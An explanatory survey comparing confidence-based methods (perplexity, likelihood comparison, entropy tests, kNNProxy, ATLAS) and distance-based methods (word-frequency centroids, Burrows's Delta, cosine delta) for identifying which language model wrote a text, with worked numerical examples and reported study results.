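# Attributing Generated Text to Its Source Model: Distance-Based and Confidence-Based Methods Compared

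## What does it mean to attribute a text to its source model?

Source-model attribution is the task of identifying which language model, called the source model, produced a given text. The candidates are the models an investigator considers possible sources. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, treat the task as classification, assigning each text one label, such as GPT, DeepSeek, LLaMA or human writer. People want these labels, for example, to trace misinformation or hold a provider accountable.

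Attributing a text can mean naming the lab, the model family or the exact model that produced it. Results depend heavily on the level chosen, so a claim to have identified the model means little unless it states the level. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Behind the Text?*, attribute texts only to a model family, so any version of GPT counts as GPT. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, had 34 models from 11 labs write stories, news articles and op-eds, then prompted other AI models to name the writer and scored the answers at all three levels. The best of these, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, gave the right lab for 59.9% of the texts, the right family for 41.0% and the exact model for 10.7%.

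Detection, or deciding whether a human or an AI wrote a text, is a separate question and currently a much easier one. On another set of documents in the same study, Fable 5.2 classed the prose of every fully human text as human and that of 96.5% of the fully AI texts as AI. The signals that mark a text as AI-written evidently carry only part of the information about which model wrote it. Ko and colleagues used scores from two established detection methods, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars, to choose among five model families. Accuracy was about 45%, compared with 20% for guessing, while several classifiers trained on labelled examples of each family passed 99% on the same test.

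Watermarking is different because the provider plants the evidence in advance. *From Text to Source* (Antoun, Sagot and Seddah, 2023) describes a common scheme in which the provider splits the vocabulary into "green" and "red" words and raises the probability of the green ones, so that a later test can detect a surplus of them. This gives explicit evidence, but only if the provider chose to embed the mark. Attribution in the sense used here works after the fact, using unintentional traces that *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models* (Suzuki, Ri and Takase, 2025) calls natural fingerprints. The drawback, as Pang and colleagues note, is that the conclusion is always probabilistic.

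The task grew out of authorship attribution between human writers, where analysts compared habits such as the use of function words, sometimes for criminal investigations. In *Authorship Attribution for Neural Text Generation*, Uchendu, Le and colleagues (2020) extended it to eight neural text generators and a class of human news articles. They posed three problems: whether two texts share a source, whether a text was written by a human or a machine, and which of *k* generators wrote it. In *Reverse Engineering Configurations of Neural Text Generation Models*, Tay, Bahri and colleagues (2020) asked whether a text also reveals its generator's settings. Both studies used systems of the GPT-2 generation, so their scores are weak evidence about current models, but the questions are still relevant.

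### How a language model produces text

Most language models write from left to right, one token at a time, a token being a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, separate two stages in each step. First the model computes a raw score *z* for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, and converts the scores into probabilities:

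*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ / *t*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *t*)

A decoder then picks one token and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The rule for picking the token is called the decoding strategy. The temperature, *t* in the formula, is also part of this strategy. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, a lower one makes likely tokens even more likely, and a higher one brings the probabilities closer together.

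Suppose that after "The weather was" a model gives "cold" a probability of 0.50, "warm" 0.30, "fine" 0.15 and "odd" 0.05. Pure sampling uses these probabilities unchanged. Top-k sampling keeps only the *k* most likely tokens, so *k* = 2 gives "cold" a probability of 0.625 and "warm" 0.375. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, which for *p* = 0.9 is "cold", "warm" and "fine". *Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains that top-p is preferred because this set shrinks when the model strongly favours a few tokens and grows when many are plausible. Lowering the temperature to 0.5 would keep all four words but raise the probability of "cold" to about 0.68.

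This matters for attribution because a text depends on the decoding strategy as well as the model. Under top-k with *k* = 2, "fine" never appears in that position, although the model assigned it a probability of 15%. An investigator who compares the text with the model's raw probabilities is therefore using a distribution that the text was not sampled from.

A model's probabilities depend on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers save the weights at intervals, and each saved state is called a checkpoint. They also fine-tune models, or train them further on a smaller dataset, for example to make them follow instructions. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses less computing power, freezes the original weights and trains only a small update to add to them. One training effort can therefore produce dozens of slightly different models, any of which might have written the text.

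Diffusion language models instead start from a row of masked positions and fill them in over several steps, in any order, using the whole sequence at each step. The record of which positions the model filled in at each step, and with what confidence, is its decoding trajectory. LLaDA, the best-known open model of this kind, learns by optimising a bound on the likelihood of a text, as *Discrete Diffusion in Large Language and Multimodal Models* (2025) explains. A left-to-right model computes the exact likelihood as a product of its token probabilities. Methods that compare exact likelihoods therefore do not transfer directly to LLaDA.

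### What an investigator may hold

An investigator has the least evidence when only the finished text is available. They can still ask a strong general-purpose model who wrote it, as Desai and colleagues did, without web access, tools or a list of candidates. The answer then depends on what the model learned in training about how other models write, and the method works poorly on texts from recent models. Fable 5.2 gave the exact name for 64% of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

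Sampling access gives the investigator much more to work with, because they can send prompts to each candidate model and collect reference outputs, which are texts known to come from it. Distance-based methods need these outputs. They turn each text into a vector of features, such as word frequencies, and pick the candidate whose reference outputs lie nearest to the text in question. Trained classifiers also use reference outputs, and they need a lot of them. Suzuki and colleagues collected up to a million texts from each of six public models and found that accuracy grew with the logarithm of the number of samples.

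Confidence-based methods also require the probabilities that each candidate model assigns to the tokens of the text. The investigator can get these if the provider returns them or the model's weights are public. The most direct method is likelihood comparison, in which the investigator scores the text under every candidate and chooses the one that gives it the highest probability. The source model wrote the text in response to a prompt, but the investigator usually has only the reply and must compute the probabilities without the prompt.

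Confidence-based methods can work without access to a candidate model's real probabilities, as long as text can be sampled from it. *LLMDet* (Wu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) approximates each candidate's perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is under a model. *kNNProxy* (2026) uses each candidate's outputs to build a substitute model, then compares the text's likelihood under the substitutes. Its accuracy averaged 0.84 across four models that are now old (GPT-3.5 Turbo, PaLM 2, Claude Instant and Llama 2).

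The richest evidence is a log of the generation itself, which in practice only whoever ran the model is likely to have. In *Every Step Counts*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute the outputs of diffusion language models from their decoding trajectories. They call the setting "gray-box" when the log includes confidences and "black-box" when it shows only the tokens at each step. The term "black-box" can mislead, because even in that setting the investigator sees every intermediate step and so knows far more than a reader of the finished text. With a complete log from an ordinary left-to-right model, one could run the generation again and compare the outputs. Hydari and Iqbal point out that the same model, context, decoder and random-number state reproduce the same output, although small numerical differences in commercial services may prevent an exact match.

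Access determines what information a method can use, but not the rule that turns that information into a score, and it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other. Li and colleagues, for instance, include a baseline that treats the model's confidences at each step as a vector and measures its distance to each candidate's average, so it applies a distance rule to confidence information. If such a method beats perplexity, the improvement may come from the distance rule or from keeping the step-by-step detail that perplexity averages away. Separating these explanations requires an experiment that varies the information and the rule independently.

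### Four scenarios

How hard attribution is depends above all on how the candidates are related. Four cases cover most of what researchers have tested:

- The candidates are unrelated models, from different developers and with different training data.
- The candidates share training data. Suzuki and colleagues trained models from scratch on the same corpus and varied only the size, a training setting or the random seed. Two fine-tuning runs from one starting checkpoint on one dataset, which Li and colleagues tested, belong here too.
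- The candidates are checkpoints of one training run, saved at different points.
- There is only one model, and the candidates are different decoding strategies. Tay and colleagues did this with Grover, a generator of news articles, under several values of top-k and top-p.

Much of what separates unrelated models seems to come from their training data. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) tested this with a classifier that had learned to tell three web datasets apart but had never seen model output. The classifier sorted text from three models, each trained on one of those datasets, with 89.15% accuracy, compared with 89.76% on the original data. If the models' training data did not differ, much of this signal should disappear. Consistent with this, Li and colleagues found that different models were easiest to separate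 and checkpoints from the same training run were hardest.

The border between the first two cases is blurry because models can be unrelated to different degrees. Antoun and colleagues note that the open models in their study drew largely on the same public text collections, and their classifier often confused GPT-2 with Cerebras-GPT, a model from another company with the same architecture and partly overlapping training data.

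The source model is always the same in the fourth case, but the case matters because a classifier can mistake differences in decoding for differences between models. If one candidate's reference outputs come from a low temperature and another's from a high one, a classifier can score well by learning to tell the temperatures apart. Both Antoun and colleagues and Li and colleagues therefore held the decoding strategy constant across the models they compared.

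### Closed sets, open sets and scores

Closed-set attribution assumes that the source is among the candidates. A likelihood comparison over four models is closed-set because one of the four always has the highest likelihood, even when a fifth model wrote the text. Open-set attribution allows the answer "none of these". The image-forensics paper *Unknown Aware AI-Generated Content Attribution* (2026) describes methods that add an explicit "unknown" class. Leaving out the list of candidates does not make attribution open-set. Desai and colleagues gave no list in their prompt but asked for a name, and two of their five detectors mostly answered OpenAI or Anthropic, regardless of the actual source.

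The simplest measure of success is accuracy, the share of texts labeled correctly, which should be reported with the chance rate. With *m* equally common candidates, guessing is right 1/*m* of the time. Suzuki and colleagues' best classifier reached 85.0% on six public models, where the chance rate was 16.7%, and 46.1% on three models that differed only in their random seed, where it was 33.3%. The second result shows that a trace exists, but it would be reckless to accuse anyone based on it.

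Accuracy also depends on a choice of threshold, which the accuracy figure doesn't show. Suppose a method gives each text a score for "model A wrote this". Five texts from A score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, and five from other models score 0.75, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With the threshold at 0.55, the method gets eight of the ten right, an accuracy of 80%. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen text from A scores higher than a randomly chosen text from another model, so guessing gives 50%. In this example, the text from A scores higher in 20 of the 25 possible pairs, so the AUC is also 80%.

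If no false accusations are acceptable, the threshold must rise above 0.75, and the method then catches only two of A's five texts. Its true positive rate is 40% at a false positive rate of zero. Studies usually fix the false positive rate at 5% or 1%. Measuring rates that low takes far more than five texts that did not come from A, since even with a hundred, 1% is a single text.

Li and colleagues report the share of true cases caught at a low false positive rate because a wrong attribution can be harmful. This share can be very different from the AUC. On programming tasks, their distance rule over step-by-step confidences separated two different diffusion models with an AUC of 89.8%, but it caught 13.5% of the true cases at a false positive rate of 1%.

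## How do confidence-based methods decide which model wrote a text?

Confidence-based methods all start from token probabilities but use them differently. Some compute one perplexity and compare it with a threshold, others feed the perplexities from several models into a classifier, and others rank the candidate models directly by comparing likelihoods. Despite their shared starting point, these methods can have different weaknesses. For example, a likelihood comparison can succeed where a single perplexity carries no information.

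### Perplexity, entropy and cross-entropy

Let *p*_A(*y*ₙ) be the probability that model A gives to the *n*th token of a text, given everything before it. The log-likelihood of the text is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Changing the sign and dividing by the number of tokens *N* gives the log-perplexity:

*L*_A = −(1/*N*) Σₙ log₂ *p*_A(*y*ₙ)

With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 1 bit, one with a probability of 0.25 contributes 2 bits, and one with a probability of 0.05 contributes about 4.3 bits. Perplexity is 2 raised to the power of *L*_A. A text that averages 3 bits per token has a perplexity of 8, as if there had been eight equally likely tokens at every step. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which changes the unit but not the perplexity.

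Perplexity measures a text that already exists. Entropy is the number of bits per token to expect when A both writes the text and scores it:

*H*(A) = −Σ *p*_A(*y*) log₂ *p*_A(*y*), summed over every token *y* in the vocabulary

If B writes the text and A scores it, the expected number is the cross-entropy:

*H*(B, A) = −Σ *p*_B(*y*) log₂ *p*_A(*y*)

The cross-entropy is never lower than B's entropy. The difference, *H*(B, A) − *H*(B), is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of B from A, and it is zero only when the two models assign identical probabilities. A real language model's probabilities change at every position, so researchers compute these quantities token by token and average them over the text.

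### Why one perplexity can fail

Suppose two models have a vocabulary of only three tokens and use the same probabilities at every step.

| Token | Probability under A | Bits under A | Probability under B | Bits under B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| y | 0.25 | 2 | 0.4 | 1.32 |
| z | 0.25 | 2 | 0.1 | 3.32 |

A text from A averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.5 bits per token under A, and a text from B averages 0.5 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.5 bits. B uses y more often and z less often than A does, but both tokens contribute 2 bits under A, so the average stays the same. A's perplexity is therefore about 2.83 in both cases, and no threshold on it can separate the two sources, however long the text.

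Scoring the same text under B as well helps tell the two models apart. B's own text averages 1.361 bits per token under B, so the likelihood comparison favours B by about 0.139 bits per token. Over 100 tokens the difference is 13.9 bits, so B gives such a text a probability about 15,000 times higher than A does. For text from A, the comparison favours A by 0.161 bits per token. These are averages, and a short text from B that happens to contain many z's will look like A's. The comparison picks the wrong model for about 18% of B's texts at 10 tokens and about 1% at 100.

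Real models are rarely matched this perfectly, but a single perplexity still distinguishes them poorly. In *Origin Tracing and Detecting of LLMs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) plotted the perplexities of texts from several sources under one scoring model at a time, such as GPT-2 or GPT-Neo. The distributions had different peaks but overlapped far too much to sort the texts by source. A hand-picked threshold on GPT-2's perplexity was better at separating GPT-2's texts from human ones. It caught 89% of GPT-2's texts but also flagged 21% of the human texts.

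### Comparing likelihoods across candidates

In theory, no rule makes fewer mistakes on average than the likelihood comparison, provided the candidate models are equally common and the investigator has the exact probabilities that produced the text. A distance-based method could at best match it under these conditions. But an investigator often lacks the prompt, the decoding settings or the model's real probabilities, and then the guarantee no longer holds.

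Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari (2025), in *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution*, study how to decide which of two groups of models a text came from, such as those a company has approved and those it has banned. Their test attributes the text to the banned group if some banned model gives it a lower log-perplexity than every approved model does. They prove that both kinds of error, false accusations and missed cases, fall exponentially with the number of tokens.

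Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the proof can't use the usual results for independent draws. Radvand and colleagues instead take the number of bits needed to encode each token and subtract the number expected at that position, given the text so far. The difference averages zero whatever came before (mathematicians call such a sequence martingale differences). Positive and negative differences tend to cancel, and the chance that their average stays far from zero falls exponentially with length. So if B wrote the text, its log-perplexity settles near B's entropy under B and near the cross-entropy under A, and the gap between the two settles near the KL divergence. The method picks the wrong model only if chance fluctuations close that gap.

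The proof assumes that the candidates are "distinguishable", which for this test means that the KL divergence between them, averaged along the text, stays above some fixed positive amount in both directions. When this gap is small, the bound requires about four times as much text each time the gap halves. Adding candidates has less effect, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of their number. The paper also shows that exponential decay is the best that any test can guarantee in general.

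Radvand and colleagues tried the comparison on four real models: Llama 2, Llama 3, Falcon and Qwen. They gave each model the first 30 tokens of 500 news articles and 500 Wikipedia passages, and had it produce a 300-token version of each. They then tested each model in turn against the other three. The false positive rate never exceeded 2%. The test missed none of the texts by Llama 2 or Qwen and at most 4% of those by Falcon, but it missed 14% of Llama 3's news articles and 10% of its Wikipedia passages.

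The authors conclude that errors concentrate within a family, since Llama 2 and Llama 3 are close relatives. That is plausible, but the error rates suggest it is only part of the explanation. Falcon had a 2% false positive rate on news, and the test missed no news articles by Llama 2 or Qwen. If the authors scored the same texts throughout, the articles wrongly attributed to Falcon must have come from Llama 3, so some errors occurred between families.

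### Testing one model against everyone else

A likelihood comparison is closed-set, meaning it can only choose among known candidates. For the open-set question of whether model A wrote a text or not, Radvand and colleagues propose a second test that uses only A's probabilities. The investigator computes the text's log-perplexity under A and A's average entropy along the same text, which is the log-perplexity expected if A wrote it. If the two differ by no more than a chosen tolerance, the test attributes the text to A. The default assumption is that A did not write the text, so anyone who claims it did must provide the evidence.

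Subtracting the entropy from the log-perplexity corrects for how predictable the subject is. A factual passage has low perplexity under most models, whoever wrote it, so a threshold on perplexity alone will confuse human-written factual passages with machine-written ones. One experiment compared human Wikipedia passages with versions that Qwen had continued, and set the threshold to flag at most 1% of the human ones. Log-likelihood alone caught 1% of Qwen's texts and entropy alone caught none, but the difference between log-perplexity and entropy caught 72%. Qwen supplied the probabilities in all three cases, so the improvement came from how the method combined them. On news articles and stories, log-likelihood alone already caught at least 99% of Qwen's texts, so subtracting the entropy could add almost nothing.

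"Distinguishable" has a stricter meaning for this test. The cross-entropy of the other source under A must differ from A's own entropy, and a positive KL divergence does not ensure that. The difference breaks down as follows:

*H*(B, A) − *H*(A) = KL divergence of B from A + *H*(B) − *H*(A)

If B writes more predictably than A, the last two terms can cancel the first, as in the three-token example, where 0.139 + 1.361 − 1.5 = 0. That pair meets the condition for the likelihood comparison but not the one for the entropy test, which would attribute B's long texts to A almost every time. The entropy test does work when the question is whether B wrote the text, because a text from A averages 1.661 bits under B, while B's entropy is 1.361 bits.

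Radvand and colleagues show that such cancellation cannot occur if the average KL divergence exceeds A's average entropy. This condition is demanding, and in the example the divergence would have to be above 1.5 bits to meet it, more than ten times its actual value.

The experiments do not show how often this problem arises between real models, because they compared A only with human writers. They also used a one-sided version of the test, which attributes a text to A whenever its log-perplexity is not much *higher* than expected. This version would attribute a highly predictable text from another model to A. The results are weak evidence that the test separates one model from another, though they are good evidence that it separates a known model from people.

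The proven guarantees are also much looser than the test's performance in experiments. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and a tolerance of 1.44 bits per token, texts must be tens of thousands of tokens long before the formula guarantees that the test will miss fewer than 5% of A's texts. In the experiments, the share of texts caught stopped improving between 30 and 150 tokens in most settings. An investigator testing a one-page essay would therefore be relying on the experiments rather than the theorem.

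### Perplexities as features

Sniffer, which Li, Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, scores a text under four open models: GPT-2, GPT-Neo, GPT-J and LLaMA. None of them has to be the source of the text. Because these models split text into different tokens, Sniffer converts their scores to a common list of words. A word that covers several tokens gets their average score, and if one token covers several words, each word gets that token's score. Sniffer also rescales each model's scores by that model's average over the whole dataset.

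It then builds a vector of 22 numbers:

- the average score under each of the four models;
- for each of the six pairs of models, the share of words that score lower under the first than under the second;
- for each pair, two correlations between the models' word-by-word scores.

A linear classifier, trained on labelled texts from each source, predicts the source from the vector. It uses the same kind of information as a likelihood comparison, but learns its decision rule from the training texts. For example, it can learn the typical pattern of scores that ChatGPT's texts receive from four other models. Sniffer correctly identified 82% of ChatGPT's texts this way, without access to ChatGPT's probabilities.

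The method's overall accuracy was 86.0% across five classes: GPT-2, GPT-J and GPT-Neo (combined as one class), LLaMA, ChatGPT and human writers. It recognised only 60% of the human texts. The models are now long out of date, but the comparison between versions of the method is still informative. Accuracy was 77.3% with only the four average scores, rose to 81.4% with the pairwise shares, and reached 86.0% with the correlations. The change was largest for LLaMA, whose share of correctly identified texts rose from 49% to 84%. The classifier was linear in every version, so the improvement came from keeping word-by-word detail that is lost in averaging.

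Access to the source model's own probabilities also helped. At the time, OpenAI's interface returned them for a version of GPT-3. When Li, Wang and colleagues added that model as a fifth scorer, accuracy in a test with very little training data rose from 68.1% to 76.0%. The general approach still works reasonably well on newer models. When Ko and colleagues rebuilt Sniffer with newer scoring models, it reached 76% on five current model families, compared with about 45% for a single detection score.

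### Tokenizers, prompts and hidden probabilities

Sniffer's word alignment addresses a problem with comparing per-token averages between models whose tokenizers split text differently. Suppose two models give a text a total of 60 bits, but one splits it into 15 tokens and the other into 20. Their averages are 4 and 3 bits per token, so the second model appears to fit the text better, although both assign it the same probability. Comparing totals or bits per character avoids this error.

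A model can often produce the same string from more than one sequence of tokens, but the usual score counts only one of them. Radvand and colleagues handle this problem in theory by fixing one tokenizer for each pair of models and assuming that it gives each text a single, computable token sequence. In practice, however, a model does not output probabilities for another model's tokens.

The missing prompt is harder to correct for. Suppose someone asked for a story about penguins. Given the prompt, the source model might assign "penguin" a probability of 0.3 in the first sentence, which is a surprisal (negative log probability) of 1.7 bits. Without the prompt, it might assign a probability of 0.0001, or 13.3 bits. Every candidate model's surprisal rises somewhat without the prompt, so much of the increase cancels in a likelihood comparison. But the increases will differ between models, and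 a difference of a few bits on one such word can outweigh the evidence from dozens of ordinary tokens.

The entropy test has no second candidate to cancel the penalty for a missing prompt. It counts A with a prompt and A without one as different sources, so it may fail to recognise text that A wrote. The experiments by Radvand and colleagues largely avoid this problem because their prompts were the opening words of the texts. An investigator can place a generic instruction before the text, such as a request to finish an article, and hope that it resembles the real prompt. *kNNProxy* tested this when separating human from AI text, and the AUC rose only from 95.3% to 96.1%.

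A more basic obstacle is that many closed models do not reveal their probabilities. Radvand and colleagues note that OpenAI, Cohere and Google return them through some of their interfaces, while Anthropic's Claude API does not. Providers can also withdraw access. *kNNProxy* notes that OpenAI's interface no longer returns the GPT-4 probabilities that Glimpse, an earlier detection method, relied on. Even an interface that returns probabilities may do so only for tokens the model generates, whereas attribution requires the probabilities of an existing text.

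In principle, an investigator can estimate token probabilities by sampling. At each position, the investigator gives the model the text so far, samples the next token many times, and counts how often the actual token comes up. Radvand and colleagues found that 1,000 samples per position gave nearly the same detection performance as exact probabilities in most settings. At that rate, a 300-token text requires 300,000 samples per candidate model. Even then, a rare token with a true probability of 0.0005 fails to appear in 1,000 samples about 60% of the time, which makes its estimated probability zero.

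### Building a substitute for each source

A solution that takes fewer resources is to fine-tune a copy of an open model on texts from each source, so that its probabilities approximate that source's. If all the copies come from the same open model, they share a tokenizer, so differences in tokenization are no longer a problem.

*kNNProxy* does this without any training. It runs an open model over a collection of the source's texts and, at each position, stores two things: the model's internal representation of the preceding words, as a vector, and the token that the source wrote next. This gives a large table of contexts and continuations. To score a new text, the method proceeds as follows at each position:

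1. It computes the vector for the words so far and finds the most similar contexts in the table.
2. It tallies the tokens that followed those contexts, giving closer matches more weight, and treats the result as a probability distribution.
3. It mixes this distribution with the open model's own.
4. It records the probability that the mixture gives to the actual next token.

Suppose the open model gives "chilly" a probability of 0.02 after "The weather was", but 30% of the weight falls on stored contexts that the source continued with "chilly". Mixing the two distributions equally gives a probability of 0.16. The method varies the mix by position, relying more on the table where it holds many close matches. To attribute a text, it builds one table per source, adds up the text's log-probabilities under each, and picks the source with the highest total. The method uses distances between vectors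 to compute the probabilities, but it chooses the source by comparing likelihoods.

*kNNProxy* had an average accuracy of 84% on four older models. It identified 94% of Llama 2's texts and 88% of PaLM 2's, which leaves an average of about 77% for the other two. Most of the errors involved Claude Instant. The tables came from the training portion of the same benchmark that supplied the test texts, so the score is weak evidence of accuracy on texts of a new kind.

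One of its detection results also calls for some caution about attribution. A table of GPT-4 texts distinguished Claude 3 Sonnet's texts from human ones with an AUC of 96.6%, compared with 91.6% for a table of Claude texts. A table can evidently help detect AI writing by capturing what AI texts have in common, but this doesn't help identify which model wrote them.

ATLAS (Ko et al., 2026) trains its substitutes instead. It starts from one open model, Qwen2.5-7B in the main experiments, and learns a small "source condition" for each source family. Each condition consists of a vector placed before the text and a LoRA update to the weights. Part of the update is shared by all families, and the rest is specific to each. For five families, ATLAS trains parameters equal to 0.33% of the model's total.

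During training, each text from a family adjusts only that family's condition and the common part, and only to make the text more probable. ATLAS is never trained to choose between families. It also scores the training texts without their prompts, so each condition learns what a family's writing looks like across many unseen requests. The prompt is therefore missing in both training and use, though this approach doesn't recover the prompt of a particular text.

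To attribute a text, ATLAS computes the probability of every token under every condition. It could simply add up the logarithms, as *kNNProxy* does. Instead it gives each family *k* a score between 0 and 1 at each token:

*r*ₖ = the product, over every other family *j*, of min(*p*ₖ / *p*ⱼ, 1)^(1/*T*)

Here *p*ₖ is the token's probability under family *k*'s condition, and the "min" clips each ratio at 1. If three conditions give a token probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, then with *T* = 1 the first family scores 1. The second scores 0.5, because its probability is half the first's and its ratio to the third is clipped to 1. The third scores 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Larger values of *T* bring the scores closer together. ATLAS averages the scores over all tokens and over four values of *T* (1, 2, 4 and 8), then picks the family with the highest average.

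Clipping can change which family is chosen. Suppose a text has ten tokens and the candidate families are X and Y. X's condition gives each of the first nine tokens a probability of 0.3, and Y's gives each 0.2. For the tenth token, X's gives 0.0001 and Y's gives 0.1. The first nine tokens favour X by 5.3 bits in total, but the tenth favours Y by 10, so Y has the higher sum of log probabilities. With clipping and *T* = 1, X averages 0.90 and Y averages 0.70, and X still wins once ATLAS averages over the other values of *T*.

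The case for clipping is that the probabilities come from an imitation of the model, so an extreme ratio may show only that the imitation's training data lacked a particular name or phrase. If the probabilities were exact, clipping would be a mistake, because a token that is a thousand times more likely under Y is strong evidence for Y, and clipping discards most of it.

Ko and colleagues' own comparison supports this. They kept the trained conditions fixed and changed only how the method combined the token probabilities. Clipping made almost no difference on texts like those in the training data, but it raised accuracy from 78.2% to 82.8% on texts from newer versions of the same model families, where the imitations fit less well.

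## How do distance and clustering methods decide which model wrote a text?

Distance-based methods do without token probabilities, so they also work on closed models whose interfaces return nothing but text. The simplest version has five steps:

1. Choose features, such as the frequencies of the 500 most common words.
2. Compute the features of every text, which turns each text into a vector.
3. Average the vectors of each candidate's reference outputs. This average, the centroid, serves as the candidate's profile.
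4. Measure the distance from the text in question to each centroid and pick the nearest.
5. Use the margin, or the gap between the nearest and second-nearest distances, as the score.

If a text lies 0.11 from model A's centroid, 0.16 from B's and 0.30 from C's, the method picks A with a margin of 0.05. Li and colleagues score decoding trajectories in much the same way. The margin is only the difference between the two nearest distances, so a text at distances of 5.11, 5.16 and 5.30 has the same margin, although it resembles none of the three models and probably came from another source. Open-set attribution, where the source may not be among the candidates, therefore also needs a maximum allowed distance to the nearest centroid.

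### Distance and sampling noise

The two three-token models from the previous section show how much a distance can pick up. Model A gives its tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) and model B gives them (0.5, 0.4, 0.1). Perplexity under A cannot separate the two, but token frequencies can. With plenty of reference outputs, the centroids will be almost equal to the probabilities, and the Euclidean distance between them is

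√(0² + 0.15² + 0.15²) ≈ 0.21

A single text does not exactly match its own model's centroid. In a text of *n* tokens, the share of a token with probability *p* has variance *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For a 100-token text from A, the three variances add up to 0.625/100, so the text typically lies √0.00625 ≈ 0.08 from A's centroid. The distance is almost the same for B. This noise is well below 0.21, and the nearest centroid is wrong for only 1% to 2% of texts.

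At 10 tokens, the typical noise is about 0.25, which is more than the distance between the models, and the distance rule gets about 24% of texts wrong. The likelihood comparison also gets about 24% wrong, averaged over both sources, even though it uses the exact probabilities. The distance rule is almost as accurate in this example because word order carries no information. In real text, word order does carry information, which a table of frequencies discards.

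### Choosing features

Word frequencies are the traditional features to compare, especially those of function words such as "the" and "of", which writers need on any topic. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet used "the", "and", "to" and "of" much less often than four rival chat models did, but that letter frequencies were almost identical across the five.

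In *Your Large Language Models are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2025) describe a model's fingerprint as slight differences in the frequencies of words and grammatical patterns. They found that models of the same family, such as small and large versions of LLaMA, often share a fingerprint. The 2024 version of their paper uses three kinds of n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive items). Word n-grams capture vocabulary and function words. Character n-grams capture pieces of words, which roughly correspond to the tokens models process. Part-of-speech n-grams record patterns such as "adjective, noun, verb", so they depend less on the topic.

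A newer option is to compare embeddings, which are vectors that a neural network computes for whole texts, usually so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. This complicates attribution because two models' answers to the same question can lie closer together than one model's answers to two different questions. If one candidate's reference outputs are about cooking and another's are about law, the nearest centroid will reflect the text's topic rather than its source. Sending the same prompts to every candidate prevents this difference in topic between their reference outputs, but the text being attributed may still be about something else.

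Many systems combine several kinds of features. *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026) uses 25 features of length, layout, punctuation and repetition, 17 other style measures, up to 2,500 part-of-speech n-grams, up to 10,000 word and character n-grams, and an embedding. It also removes what responses to the same prompt have in common, to make the differences between models clearer.

### Burrows's Delta and cosine delta

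A distance computed from raw word frequencies depends mostly on a few very common words. Suppose "the" makes up 6% of the text in question and 5% of a candidate model's outputs, while "perhaps" makes up 0.10% and 0.04%. The difference for "the" is about 17 times larger, even though the text uses "perhaps" two and a half times as often as the candidate.

Burrows's Delta, which John Burrows introduced in 2002 for literary texts, corrects for this by measuring each difference in standard deviations. It converts the frequency *f*ᵢ of each word into a z-score, using the mean μᵢ and standard deviation σᵢ of that word's frequency across the whole collection, and then averages the absolute differences between two texts:

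*z*ᵢ = (*f*ᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

Δ = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*z*ᵢ − *z*′ᵢ|

Here *n* is the number of words compared. If the standard deviation is 1 percentage point for the frequency of "the" and 0.02 for that of "perhaps", the two words contribute 1 and 3 to the sum. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, point out that the means cancel in the subtraction. Delta is therefore a weighted distance between frequencies, with the most weight on the words that vary least from text to text. They also split each distance into the contributions of individual words, so an investigator can list the words behind an attribution and check whether they reflect style or only subject matter.

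Scholars of disputed texts still use Delta. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) builds each author's profile from all of that author's texts in the collection. It leaves out pronouns and words that occur in too few of the texts, since these depend on the story. *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) proposes turning the distances into probabilities:

Prob(*A*ⱼ) = exp(−*c*Δⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(−*c*Δᵢ)

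These probabilities depend on the choice of *c*. With two candidates at distances of 0.8 and 1.0, the nearer one gets 55% if *c* is 1 and 88% if *c* is 10. Unless someone has set *c* using texts of known origin, the percentage is a poor guide to how often the attribution is right. The formula is also closed-set, since the probabilities add up to 100% over the listed candidates.

Cosine delta uses the same z-scores but measures the angle between the vectors, so it compares the pattern of the z-scores and ignores their overall size. Suppose a text has z-scores of (1, −0.5) on two words, candidate X has (2, −1) and candidate Y has (0.5, 0.2). Burrows's Delta is 0.75 to X and 0.60 to Y, so it picks Y. Cosine delta picks X, because the text's z-scores are exactly half of X's and the angle between them is therefore zero.

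Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2015), in *Towards a better understanding of Burrows's Delta in literary authorship attribution*, tested these measures on novels in English, French and German, with three novels by each of 25 authors per language. They grouped the novels by distance and scored the result with the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which is 1 when the groups match the authors exactly and averages 0 for random groups. Cosine delta did best throughout, and its ARI stayed above 0.9 over a wide range of word counts. They also showed that if every vector is rescaled to length 1, Euclidean distance ranks pairs of texts the same way the angle does, so the improvement over Euclidean distance comes from this rescaling.

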